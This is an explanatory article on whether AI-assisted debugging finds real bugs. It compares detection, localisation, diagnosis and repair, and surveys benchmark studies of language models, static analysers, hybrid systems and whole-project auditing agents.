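# Does AI-assisted debugging find real bugs or only perform static analysis? Detection, fault localisation and repair compared

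## What is the difference between detecting, locating, diagnosing and repairing a bug?

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and fixing it. For decades programmers did this by hand, using tools that checked code for common mistakes, paused a running program or recorded what it had done. They now also give parts of the work to large language models, which are trained on a great deal of text and code and can comment on a function, suggest where a crash comes from or write corrected code. The term "AI-assisted debugging" covers all of these uses.

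AI-assisted debugging covers at least four jobs. Defect detection reports that some code contains a bug, usually before anyone has seen the program go wrong. Fault localisation looks for the code responsible for an observed failure. Diagnosis explains how that code caused the failure. Repair changes the program to remove the bug without breaking anything else. A tool can be good at one of these and poor at another, but writing on the subject often conflates them, so a score for "localisation" could measure either locating faults or repairing them. *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models for Novice Program Fault Localization* (2025), for instance, defines localisation with language models as help in "identifying and correcting" faults, which includes repair, but two sentences later lists repair suggestions as an extra that some models offer.

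A small Python program can illustrate how detecting, locating, diagnosing and repairing a bug differ. It reads a file of scores, with one score per row and no header row, and computes their average.

```python
def load_scores(path):
    rows = open(path).read().splitlines()
    return [int(r) for r in rows[1:]]

def mean(scores):
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

The expression `rows[1:]` means "every row except the first". Whoever wrote it presumably expected a line of column names at the top. When the file has a single row containing 4, `load_scores` returns an empty list, `mean` divides by zero, and the program crashes.

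### From fault to failure

People use "bug" for several things that engineers distinguish. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, separate the fault, which is the cause; the error, which is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure; and the failure, which is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service. Zeller (2003), in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, describes the same process for software in four steps. A programmer creates a defect in the code. Some input causes the defective code to run. The code then corrupts the program's state, which Zeller calls an infection. The infection spreads through later computations until it is visible from outside as a failure. "Fault", "defect" and "bug" all mean the incorrect code. "Error" is ambiguous, since Avižienis and colleagues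 use it for the corrupted state and Zeller uses it for any deviation from what is right.

In the example the fault is `[1:]`, the corrupted state is a list with a score missing, and the failure is the crash.

A fault can sit in a program for years without causing a failure, because the chain can break at any link. If nobody calls `load_scores`, the fault has no effect. If the file is empty, the function runs but has no first row to lose, so the list is correct. If the file holds two rows, 6 and 6, the list is wrong (one score where there should be two), but the average is still 6. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it produces an error, and note that many errors never reach the system's external state. They add that most of the faults left in large, complex software are "elusive", meaning that they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and engineers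 struggle to reproduce them. The absence of failures is therefore weak evidence that code is correct, and a tool that reports a bug nobody has triggered may well be right.

Tracing a failure back along the chain to its fault is a different kind of work from noticing the failure. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020), a test reveals that a problem exists, while debugging pinpoints its location and cause. Debugging is difficult mostly because there is so much to search. Zeller shows the state of the GNU C compiler at a single moment, with 42,991 variables and 44,290 references between them, and a run passes through millions to billions of such states. One bad reference can be enough to crash the compiler.

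### Static and dynamic analysis

Static analysis draws conclusions about a program from its text, while dynamic analysis draws them from running it. Static analysis includes more than the automatic checkers that programmers usually have in mind. Avižienis and colleagues list inspections and walk-throughs by people alongside compiler checks and the tracing of data through code. By that definition, a language model that reads source code and lists suspected bugs is doing static analysis, and so is a human reviewer. The term describes only the method, so a finding from static analysis may or may not be a real bug.

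A crash in a test run shows that a program fails on one input. Testing can reveal errors but cannot show that there are none. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) explains that static analysis, by contrast, can cover all possible executions of a program if it makes the right kind of approximation. The contrast is less sharp in practice. *Static and dynamic analysis* (Ernst, 2003) observes that some methods of both kinds look at a subset of the possible executions and generalise from there.

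Bug detectors approximate because no program can answer a non-trivial question about behaviour correctly for every program it might receive, as Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. A question is non-trivial unless it has the same answer for all programs, so "Does this program ever divide by zero?" qualifies. The proof for this question rests on Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it eventually finishes. If someone had a perfect detector of divisions by zero, they could take any program P that contains no division and add a line at the end that divides by zero. Excluding division doesn't limit what P can compute, since repeated subtraction does the same work. The extended program would divide by zero exactly when P finishes, so the detector could determine whether any such P finishes, but Turing's result rules out such a detector.

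Anyone building an analyser has to choose among three limitations, which Cousot (2008) lists in *Abstract Interpretation*: the tool may run forever on some programs, miss bugs by leaving out some executions, or raise false alarms. Suppose an analyser checks `mean` but cannot establish the length of the list `scores`. If it warns about the division, it will raise a false alarm in every program that only passes in non-empty lists. If it reports nothing, it will miss the crash on the one-row file.

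Rice's theorem applies to language models too, since a model that always returns a verdict on code is itself a program. But the theorem gives no error rate, and it allows for a tool that is wrong only on contrived programs nobody would write. Cousot notes that industry already uses static analysers with very few or no false alarms for specific families of programs and properties. Experiments are needed to measure how often an AI tool misses bugs or reports ones that don't exist.

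### Who decides what is correct?

Running a program yields behaviour, and something still has to judge it. Testers call this judge an oracle: in the definition of Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. Their survey compares any practical oracle D with an ideal "ground truth" oracle G, which always gives the right answer and which nobody possesses outside the most trivial cases. If *a* stands for a run (some inputs and the observed responses), then

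- D is sound if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*): every run that it accepts is in fact correct;
- D is complete if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*): it accepts every run that is in fact correct.

A crash detector is the easiest oracle to obtain. It needs no information about what the program is meant to do, so it suits fuzzing, which runs a program on large amounts of random input to see whether anything breaks. It is close to complete, because few programs ought to crash (though Barr and colleagues mention systems for which crashing is acceptable or even desired). But it is also badly unsound. If the example program is given a file with the rows 4 and 8, it drops the 4 and returns 8 instead of the correct average, 6, and a crash detector does not flag the error. Catching it takes a test with an expected result, which somebody has to work out.

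Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to judge whether the program behaves correctly, and people make mistakes. Barr and colleagues describe an experiment by Staats and colleagues in which participants judged rules that Java programs seemed to follow, which a tool had inferred from monitoring the programs as they ran. The participants misclassified half of the incorrect rules.

Every oracle stands in for a specification, an account of what the program ought to do. The `[1:]` in `load_scores` is a fault only because the files have no header. If they had one, the code would be correct and removing `[1:]` would introduce a bug. The two functions alone don't show whether the files have a header. Without a formal specification, Zeller writes, "there are no errors, only surprises", and programmers must decide whether a given surprise is welcome. Avižienis and colleagues add that the specification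 may itself be at fault, so a program can comply with it and still fail its users. People may then disagree about whether a failure has occurred. This affects any count of "real bugs", because a tool that sees only code has to guess what the code is meant to do.

### One bug, four jobs

**Detection.** A human or machine reviewer who reads `mean` may well flag the division because an empty list will crash it. The warning is correct and useful, since an empty file crashes the program even after someone has corrected `load_scores`. But the reviewer has only detected a risk and hasn't explained why a file with a score in it would crash. To flag `[1:]` itself, the reviewer would need to know that the files lack headers.

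**Localisation** starts from the crash report, which names the line with the division. *Fixing the Defect*, a chapter of Zeller's textbook *Why Programs Fail*, describes how to get from there to the fault by following the dependences in the source code from the incorrect value back to its possible origins and checking whether each origin is also incorrect. Here, the divisor is 0 because `scores`, which came from `load_scores`, is empty. Inside that function, `rows` correctly contains the 4, but the returned list is empty. The state first becomes incorrect at `rows[1:]`, so that is the place to report, even though the crash occurred in a different function.

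A **diagnosis** is a testable theory of the whole chain of causes behind a failure. Here, the file has no header, so the slice discards its only score, the list is empty, its length is zero, and the division fails. *Scientific Debugging*, another chapter of the textbook, sets out a cycle for testing such theories, consisting of hypothesis, prediction, experiment, observation and conclusion. If the program drops the first row, a file with 4 and 8 should produce 8 without crashing, and it does. A rival theory that the program cannot read numbers from the file at all would have predicted a different result.

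By Zeller's counterfactual definition, the slice caused the crash if the crash would not have occurred without it. Taken literally, this definition makes the electricity supply a cause of every software failure, so he narrows the cause to the smallest difference between the actual situation and the closest one in which the failure does not happen. To show that something is a cause, one has to change it and watch the failure disappear. Zeller accordingly ranks ways of reasoning by the number of runs they need. Deduction from the code needs none and can find errors. Observation of a single run finds facts. Induction over several runs finds anomalies, the ways in which a failing run differs from successful ones. Only experimentation, which uses new runs to test a particular hypothesis, proves a cause. This requirement seems too strict for six lines of Python, which anyone can trace in their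 head, but it is easier to justify for the compiler with its 42,991 variables, where anyone reasoning from the text has to simplify and may leave out the thing that matters.

**Repair.** Even an experiment does not pick out the right change. Two edits stop the crash on the one-row file. One makes `mean` return 0 when the list is empty. The other replaces `rows[1:]` with `rows`, so that reading starts at the first row. Both pass the test of making the failure go away, and they are very different programs:

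| Rows in the file | Correct average | Original program | `mean` returns 0 for an empty list | Reading starts at the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | crash | 0 | 4 |
| 4, 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (none) | unspecified | crash | 0 | crash |

The change to `mean` is a symptom patch, which stops the reported failure but leaves the fault in place. In his paper's glossary, Zeller calls such a change a workaround and reserves "fix" for a change that removes the defect. Workarounds can be legitimate. Avižienis and colleagues describe maintainers who first isolate a fault with a workaround or a patch and remove the fault later. Here, though, the patched program is arguably worse than the broken one, because a 0 that looks like a real score is easier to overlook than a crash.

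If the only oracle is "the program no longer crashes on this file", both edits pass. Researchers call a patch that passes the available tests plausible, whether or not it is correct. A single test with the rows 4 and 8 and the expected answer 6 would distinguish the two edits. As the last line of the table shows, even the correct repair leaves open what the average of no scores should be, and analysing the code cannot settle that.

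Zeller concluded in 2003 that a method for finding "the" error behind a failure would also have to supply the fix, and he saw no way to do this at the time. Tools now produce candidate fixes in seconds, but that leaves the harder part of his requirement, which is showing that the fix is the right one.

### Keeping score

Two figures recur in evaluations of such tools. Precision is the share of what a tool reports that is right, and recall is the share of the known faults that it finds:

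precision = correct reports / all reports

recall = known faults found / all known faults

Suppose a project has 10 known faults and a tool makes 20 reports, 5 of which each identify a different fault. Its precision is 25% and its recall is 50%. Either figure alone is easy to inflate. A tool that flags every line has perfect recall but is useless, and one that makes a single safe report can have perfect precision. For repair, precision is the share of edits that were necessary, and recall is the share of known faults that the edits fixed.

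If the list of known bugs for the example program contains only the fault in `load_scores`, a warning about the division counts as a false alarm, even though an empty file does crash the program. An evaluator who accepts any warning connected with the crash would count the same warning as a success.

The scores also depend on the software around the model. A language model on its own only takes in and returns text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as file search, an editor and a shell (a command line for running programs). The model requests an action, receives the result and continues from there. The harness is the software that supplies these tools and passes information between them and the model. In a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing systems, the harness also scores the work. The same model can therefore do quite different jobs in different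 harnesses. If it has no means of running code, it is limited to static analysis. With a shell, it can run the program and carry out the experiments that Zeller's test of a cause requires. If the harness provides a failing test at the start, the bug has already been detected before the model begins.

| Job | What the tool receives | What it must produce | What would show success |
|---|---|---|---|
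| Detection | Code, usually with no sign of trouble | A report that particular code contains a fault | The behaviour in question violates the specification, for example on a valid input that triggers it |
| Localisation | Code and a known failure, such as a crash report or a failing test | The code responsible for that failure | The program's state is sound before that code runs and corrupted after it |
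| Diagnosis | Code, a known failure and, ideally, a way to run the program | An account of the chain from fault to failure | Its predictions hold in new runs, and the failure disappears when the supposed cause does |
| Repair | Code, a known fault or failure, and some statement of the intended behaviour | A changed program | The failure is gone, other inputs that the fault affected now give correct results, and behaviour that was correct stays so |

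## Can a model that only reads code tell faulty code from correct code?

A language model that only reads code does static analysis, like a conventional analyser, but it produces warnings very differently and makes different mistakes.

### Two routes to a verdict

A conventional analyser applies rules that somebody wrote beforehand. Some rules are little more than patterns. The tool Semgrep, according to *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), matches its rules against a program's syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure. Other rules follow a value through the program. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *KNighter*, give an example from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. There a function named `devm_kzalloc` reserves memory and returns its address, or a null address if the reservation fails. Code that uses a null address can crash the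 system. The rule (engineers call it a checker) runs inside an analyser that steps through the program's paths with symbols in place of actual values:

1. After a call to `devm_kzalloc`, the checker marks the returned address as unchecked.
2. When the code copies that address into another variable, the checker links the two.
3. When the path goes through a test for null, such as `if (!ptr)`, the checker marks the address as checked.
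4. When the code uses an address that is still unchecked, the checker raises an alarm.

To find security flaws, analysers often use taint analysis, which follows untrusted input. *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) defines it over a graph whose nodes are the program's expressions and statements and whose edges show where data or control can flow. Untrusted input enters at sources and can do harm at sinks, such as a command that executes whatever text it receives. Sanitizers are nodes that make the input safe. The analyser reports a source and a sink if the graph contains a path from the source to the sink that passes through no sanitizer.

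Unlike a checker, a language model takes the code and a question as one stretch of text, then repeatedly computes which fragments are likely to come next and picks one. It produces its verdict, such as the word "vulnerable", in the same way. The model may first write out reasoning that traces values much as a checker does, but nothing makes it visit every path. Within a single function this can work well. When Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepoAudit*, showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet a function from a real project, it listed the paths that execution could take and identified two conditions that could not both hold. When given all five functions involved in a null-address bug at once, the same model reported that almost every address in use was null. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that the models it studied made almost no errors about the local structure of code, and that their wrong verdicts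 were errors of judgement.

Judgement matters most when a bug depends on intent. No general rule forbids dropping the first row of a file, so an analyser has no rule for flagging `rows[1:]` in the score-averaging program. A model can draw on names, comments and similar programs in its training data. Here that evidence would probably lead it to miss the bug, because programmers routinely skip the first line of a file to get past a header.

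A clean verdict from a sound static analyser can also be trusted more than one from a model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that one failing execution confirms a bug, but dismissing a warning means ruling out every such execution. A sound analyser can do that because it tracks every value that a variable could have, and usually some that it couldn't. If none of them leads to the error, the error cannot happen in the program as analysed. A model's explanation gives no such assurance, however plausible it sounds. Many everyday analysers don't either. According to AcaWiki's summary of *A few billion lines of code later*, a paper by the builders of the analyser Coverity, commercial products came to accept missed bugs almost as standard practice.

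A static analyser run twice on the same code with the same rules should raise the same alarms, unless it hits a time limit. A model normally chooses each piece of its output partly at random, so it can flag a function on one run and clear it on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random these choices are.

### Bugs that no rule describes

Rule-based analysers are a weaker baseline than their wide use might suggest. *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (Habib and Pradel, 2018) tested three popular ones, Error Prone, Infer and SpotBugs, on 594 bugs from 15 Java projects, each with the developers' own fix. The tools issued 5,247 warnings. The researchers kept a warning if it fell on a line that the fix changed, or if it disappeared after the fix. They then read the 153 remaining candidates to check whether each one described the bug. Together, the tools found 27 of the 594 bugs,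 or 4.5%.

Reading the warnings mattered because a warning on a faulty line could be unrelated to the bug. In one case, the fix added a range check to a method, but the warning on the same line was about a missing `@Override` annotation. An earlier study by Thung and colleagues (2012) counted any warning on a faulty line as a detection and reported detection rates of 50% to 95%, but one of its tools flagged up to 57% of all lines.

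Habib and Pradel also examined a random sample of 20 missed bugs. Fourteen were specific to the application, such as a forgotten special case, and matched no pattern that the tools supported. It was often hard to decide whether the behaviour was intended. The fault in `load_scores` is of this kind. Tools may miss some bugs because nobody has yet written rules to catch them. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023) summarises a study in which Mehrpour and LaToza (2022) turned problems found in code review into rules and estimated that static analysis might detect up to three quarters of defects.

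### A function and its fixed version

The most direct test is to show a model a faulty function and, separately, the same function after the fix. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding et al., 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions that includes such pairs. The faults are known vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could exploit). The two versions share at least 80% of their code, according to *Learning to Focus* (2025), so a model cannot succeed by recognising the general look of risky code. It gets credit for a pair only if it flags the faulty version and clears the fixed one. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, did this for 12.94% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each function.

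Models have improved a lot since then, but their scores on this test have barely changed. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs, asking about each function three times and taking the majority verdict. The table shows four of the models and two artificial strategies for comparison. Many published evaluations report only F1, which combines precision and recall into one number: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

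| | Right on both | Flags both | Clears both | Wrong on both | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.67 |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Flag everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 of the four models but the fewest correct pairs. It flags most of the code as faulty, which raises its F1 because half of the test set is faulty.

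The coin gets about as many pairs right as the best model, but it gets just as many the wrong way round. Any strategy that flags every function with the same probability *p* gets *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right and the same share the wrong way round. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the second share from the first, which gives any such strategy a net score of zero. On this measure, Grok 4.3 scores about 22 percentage points, Opus 4.8 about 16 and GPT-5.2 about 9. Opus 4.8 seldom gives different answers to the two versions, but when it does, it has them the right way round nine times in ten. For 37 of the 68 models, most of them small, the net score was indistinguishable from zero.

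Current models do detect the fix to some extent, but their verdicts depend mostly on the text that both versions share. How much this counts against them is less clear. Some functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, so nobody could tell from the function alone, and no one measured how well people do on these pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk also used a single prompt, and stronger models have appeared since.

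Some evidence suggests that a model's verdict doesn't use all the information the model has about the code. A simple classifier trained on the internal activations of smaller models (the numbers they compute while reading) ranked the faulty version above the fixed one in 78% of pairs whose two versions were nearly equal in length. However, its accuracy fell to around chance when the fix had removed code, so it may have learned to recognise added safety checks. Cichoń and Dmitruk also cite a much higher result on PrimeVul, where a system by Wang and Huang (2026) got 64% of 435 pairs right. In that system, several model agents first write a contract for how the code should behave. The result is consistent with the idea that models often lack a specification they need, although one result from one system is weak evidence.

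### When most code is correct

Test sets like these are half faulty, and ordinary code is not. Suppose a detector catches 80% of faulty functions and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct ones, and somebody runs it on 10,000 functions. If half of them are faulty, it makes 4,000 correct reports and 250 false ones, a precision of 94%. If 1% are faulty, it makes 80 correct reports and 495 false ones, and its precision is 14%. The detector hasn't changed. In general, with recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share π of faulty functions,

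precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

If 1% of functions are faulty and a model catches 80% of them, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.8% for even half of its reports to be correct. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) measured false-alarm rates of 10% to 50% for six models that judged single functions, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those rates, only 7.5% to 1.6% of reports would be correct, so a developer would have to read at least a dozen, on average, to find one real fault.

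### Editing code that was already correct

A false alarm wastes time, and it can also create a bug if the tool then "fixes" the correct code. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) measured how often that happens in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*. They picked 20 competitive programming problems at random and, for each one, 40 C++ programs that people had submitted. The programs, some correct and some not, had a median length of about 40 lines. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its problem's hidden tests (23 on average) within a time limit.

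A model then looked for bugs and fixed what it found. The researchers fed the result back to it with no record of earlier rounds, for up to 100 rounds, and the model could neither run the code nor see the tests. In one version of the experiment it rewrote the whole file each time. In the other it made a single edit, for the most important bug, and could answer that there was none. Wang-Lin and colleagues calculated two rates over all the rounds:

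repair rate α = P(correct after the round | incorrect before it)

damage rate β = P(incorrect after the round | correct before it)

The table gives the rates for programs that started out correct, with the temperature at zero. These programs can still have a repair rate because a later round can fix what an earlier round broke.

| Model | Kind of edit | Repair rate α | Damage rate β |
|---|---|---|---|
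| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Single edit | 0.041 | 0.424 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Single edit | 0.062 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole file | 0.040 | 0.165 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Whole file | 0.016 | 0.099 |

In the worst of these cases, a round of attempted fixes broke a correct program 42% of the time and repaired a faulty one 4% of the time. Whether such a round does more good than harm again depends on the base rate, the share *q* of programs that are faulty. If α is the rate at which the round repairs faulty programs and β the rate at which it breaks correct ones, it repairs *q*α of all programs and breaks (1 − *q*)β, so it helps only when *q* exceeds β / (α + β). For Qwen's single edits that threshold is 91%, assuming the average rates are constant.

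Rewriting whole files did less damage. At a temperature of 0.7, the damage rate fell below 2% for both models, but the repair rate fell below 1%. Repairs exceeded damage in one setting, where Gemini rewrote initially incorrect programs at temperature zero, repairing 10.1% per round and damaging 7.3%. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can keep a program's logic consistent when it writes the whole program, whereas an isolated edit often needs a second edit to compensate.

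Single edits also led to more cycles, in which the model makes a change and later reverses it. In one cycle, Gemini changed a length from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round, and gave a reason each time. At temperature zero, a program that returns to an earlier state will repeat the cycle forever. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one.

The researchers then examined Qwen's activations. They averaged them over files that the model labelled buggy with more than 90% probability, and subtracted the average over files that it labelled bug-free with the same confidence. The resulting direction separated the two groups almost perfectly in the later layers of the network. When they shifted the activations against this direction, the model stopped editing, so it preserved every correct program and repaired none of the buggy ones. When they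 shifted the activations along it, the model found more bugs but often tried to replace lines that weren't in the file. It described a program that only printed "Hello, World!" as "correct and contains a bug". Unlike the classifier that Cichoń and Dmitruk trained on real before-and-after labels, this direction tracks the model's own verdict, so it can't be used to check whether the verdict is right.

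Both models are small, and Wang-Lin and colleagues left larger models, multi-file programs and tasks with an exact goal to future work. The damage rates are therefore weak evidence of how a strong agent that can run tests would perform. GPT-5.2's row in the paired test shows that larger models also flag correct code, but not how often they go on to break it.

### Combining models with analysers

Rule-based analysers miss many bugs because nobody has written the rules that would catch them, while models raise too many false alarms. Several systems try to avoid both problems by using a model to supply the missing knowledge and an analyser to trace paths through the code.

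IRIS does this for taint analysis. The analyser CodeQL comes with hand-made lists of sources and sinks for more than 360 Java library modules, but the lists have gaps. In the library cron-utils, for example, text from a user could end up in an error message that another library then executed as code, and CodeQL missed the flaw because it had no entry for the method concerned. IRIS collects the library calls and public parameters in a project, asks a model which of them are sources or sinks, passes the labels to CodeQL, and then uses the model to filter out false alarms among the paths that CodeQL reports. On 120 known vulnerabilities, one per project, CodeQL alone found 27 and IRIS with GPT-4 found 55. IRIS also found four previously unreported vulnerabilities. Precision remained poor, as on average 84.82% of its alarms with GPT-4 were false, about five points fewer than for CodeQL alone.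 Since the benchmark lists only one flaw per project, some of the alarms counted as false may point to real flaws.

In KNighter, the model itself writes checkers from past kernel fixes, including the `devm_kzalloc` checker above. For each fix, the model describes the bug pattern, plans a checker and writes it. The system then runs the checker on the code before and after the fix, and accepts it only if the warnings drop after the fix. This applies the paired test to the checker, and the test is hard to pass. Of 273 failed attempts, 173 missed the bug and 34 flagged both versions. Still, 39 of 61 past fixes yielded a valid checker, at a cost of about $0.24 per fix. A finished checker can scan the kernel's 30 million lines without running the model on each one.

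KNighter uses the model again at the end to sort the reports. Of 90 that the model classified as real bugs, Yang and colleagues confirmed 61 by hand and rejected 29, a false-alarm share of 32.2%. In all, KNighter's checkers found 92 new bugs, which had been in the kernel for 4.3 years on average. Developers had confirmed 77 of them and fixed 57. Their confirmation is much stronger evidence than a score on a test set, because they maintain the code.

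Researchers disagree about how much of the work to give the model. QLCoder has an agent write complete CodeQL queries from information about known vulnerabilities, and *Less Is More* (2026) reports that it succeeded on 53.4% of IRIS's benchmark. QLCoder's developers found that the agent did worse when it could compile and run queries without limits, because it overused the tools.

RepoAudit goes furthest, doing without a conventional analyser. Ordinary code tracks which function to visit next, and the model reads one function at a time, following something such as a null value from where it arises to where the program uses it. Further checks test whether the conditions along the whole path can all be true at once. On 15 projects, 40 of its 51 reports were correct, compared with 7 of 9 for Infer. It reported 185 new bugs in ten other projects, and developers confirmed or fixed 174 of them.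 It did less well in the tests in *BugScope* (2025), where its F1 was 0.38, partly because of false alarms about division by zero and out-of-bounds access. Infer scored 0.05 in those tests, but it could process only 22 of the 40 cases.

### Who gets to dismiss a warning

A model can also filter the alarms that a static analyser raises. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at the Chinese company Tencent, methods that combined a model with static analysis removed 94% to 98% of false alarms while keeping recall high. But every dismissal risks hiding a real bug. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe one in an Android sound driver, where an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had all dismissed the warning. The code rejects any value above 16 and then uses the value to limit a loop that writes to a 16-item array. A large negative number also passes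 the check, and it can turn into 17 when the program converts it to a shorter number type, which lets the loop write past the end of the array.

In EVIDENT, the model writes a small C program that sets up the surroundings of the suspicious code, but a sound analyser, Frama-C/Eva, determines whether the error can occur there. The model might write a mistaken assumption into this program, such as that a value lies between 0 and 16. EVIDENT therefore makes numeric inputs range over everything their type allows, and checks that the program still exercises the reported path. If the checks fail or the analyser can't rule out the error, EVIDENT keeps the warning.

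The researchers compared it with BugLens and the coding agent Codex on 200 warnings from Android drivers, of which 160 were false alarms and 40 were confirmed bugs. BugLens and Codex both leave the decision to the model. All four rows use GPT-5.5.

| Method | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, with instructions to avoid losing bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
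| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |

EVIDENT lost no bugs with three other models either. When the researchers kept its small programs but let GPT-5.5 make the final decision, GPT-5.5 dismissed four bugs. EVIDENT's zero deserves some caution because all but one of the 40 bugs came from the same detector, and the researchers had developed their checks on these same 200 warnings, though with a different model. The checks catch common mistakes in the small program but cannot prove that it preserves every failing run. EVIDENT has the lowest accuracy of the four, because accuracy counts keeping a false alarm as heavily as dismissing a real bug.

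## When AI searches a whole project, are the bugs it reports real?

Most of the tests described so far gave the tool a single function, a short program or an analyser's warning, or specified the kind of bug to look for. An agent that audits a whole project has to decide where to look and what counts as a bug. Its reports are also harder to score, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real project.

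### Maintainers' fixes as an answer key

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) used later fixes to compile a partial list of real bugs. They took copies of 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected the bugs that the maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) fixed over the next 18 months. If a bug was already in the January copy, an agent auditing that copy could have reported it. The projects are written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and none has more than 200,000 lines of code. They include a web framework, a PDF library and a charting tool.

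The difficulty lies in dating the bugs, since a fix made in 2026 may correct a mistake that somebody introduced in 2025. The projects had 13,254 commits (recorded changes) in the period, and the researchers narrowed them down in stages, with GPT-5.6 Terra doing most of the reading:

1. Simple rules and the model picked out 4,296 commits that corrected how a program behaves when it runs.
2. The model split these commits into 4,763 candidate bugs, because one commit can fix several.
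3. The researchers traced the lines that each fix changed back to the January copy, allowing for renamed files and shifted lines. They dropped a bug if its code did not exist yet, which left 3,345.
4. An agent with access to the full history checked whether each bug was already present in January. It excluded bugs that a later change had introduced, and bugs that needed a kind of input the old version never supported. This left 2,501.
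5. Merging duplicates left 2,457.

An agent rarely describes a bug in the same words as the people who fixed it, so matching their descriptions takes judgement. The researchers first discarded pairs of descriptions that had too little code or vocabulary in common. They then used Gemini 3.5 Flash to check whether fixing the root cause of either bug in a remaining pair would also fix the other. By that rule, a report about the division in `mean` would not match a fix to `load_scores`, since an empty file crashes the program either way. In a trial on 307 findings with 67 expert-confirmed matches, the procedure had 98.8% precision and 97.6% recall.

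### Longer lists, same precision

When given a plain request to audit a whole project, the agents stopped early. Across all 20 projects, Claude Sonnet 5 reported 86 bugs and GPT-5.6 Luna reported 65, and each found less than 1% of the known bugs.

Paina and colleagues therefore built a harness that divides a project into small groups of files and starts a fresh agent session for each group, 740 sessions in all. The most complex files get a session to themselves. Each agent receives the full text of its files, a summary of what the project does and which inputs it supports, and excerpts of code that calls those files or that those files call. It can open the rest of the project but can't see the project's history or use the internet. Recall rose to 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 7.6% for Luna.

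The table shows some of the results. The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

| Model and reasoning effort | Findings | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% | $131 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | $73 |
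| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium, without the harness | 65 | 0.9% | 32.3% | $1 |

None of the ten models, in any configuration, exceeded 20.8% recall or, with the harness, 8.1% precision. Recall was closely tied to how many bugs a model reported (correlation 0.94), while precision barely changed. Using a stronger model or more reasoning mostly increased the number of bugs reported.

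### How 8% and 85% can both be right

Although the agents' precision was only 8%, other models confirmed about 85% of the findings on which they reached a verdict. The researchers took 100 findings from each of nine models and had two judge models each try to write a proof-of-concept input that a real user could supply and that would trigger the bug. If the judges disagreed, two stronger models took over, and if those also disagreed, the researchers excluded the finding as inconclusive. The judges confirmed 96% of the findings that matched a maintainer's fix and 84% of those that didn't.

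Precision here is the share of findings that match a list of fixes, while the 85% is the share that are real bugs. Out of 100 typical findings, about 7 match something the maintainers fixed within 18 months, about 78 are other real bugs, and about 15 are mistakes. The share of real bugs is much higher than the base-rate calculation for single functions would suggest, possibly because an auditing agent chooses what to report instead of having to judge every function.

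Even a perfect bug finder would score low against this list, because maintainers keep fixing old bugs after the 18 months end. From the rate of fixes so far, Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would fix 5,200 to 5,900 of the January bugs within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. A tool that reported exactly those bugs would have a precision of 47% on the smallest estimate (2,457 / 5,200) and 26% on the largest (2,457 / 9,400), because the list includes only 2,457 of them. This ceiling is rough because it extrapolates 18 months of data to ten years, but its lower end is still three times the best precision that any agent reached with the harness.

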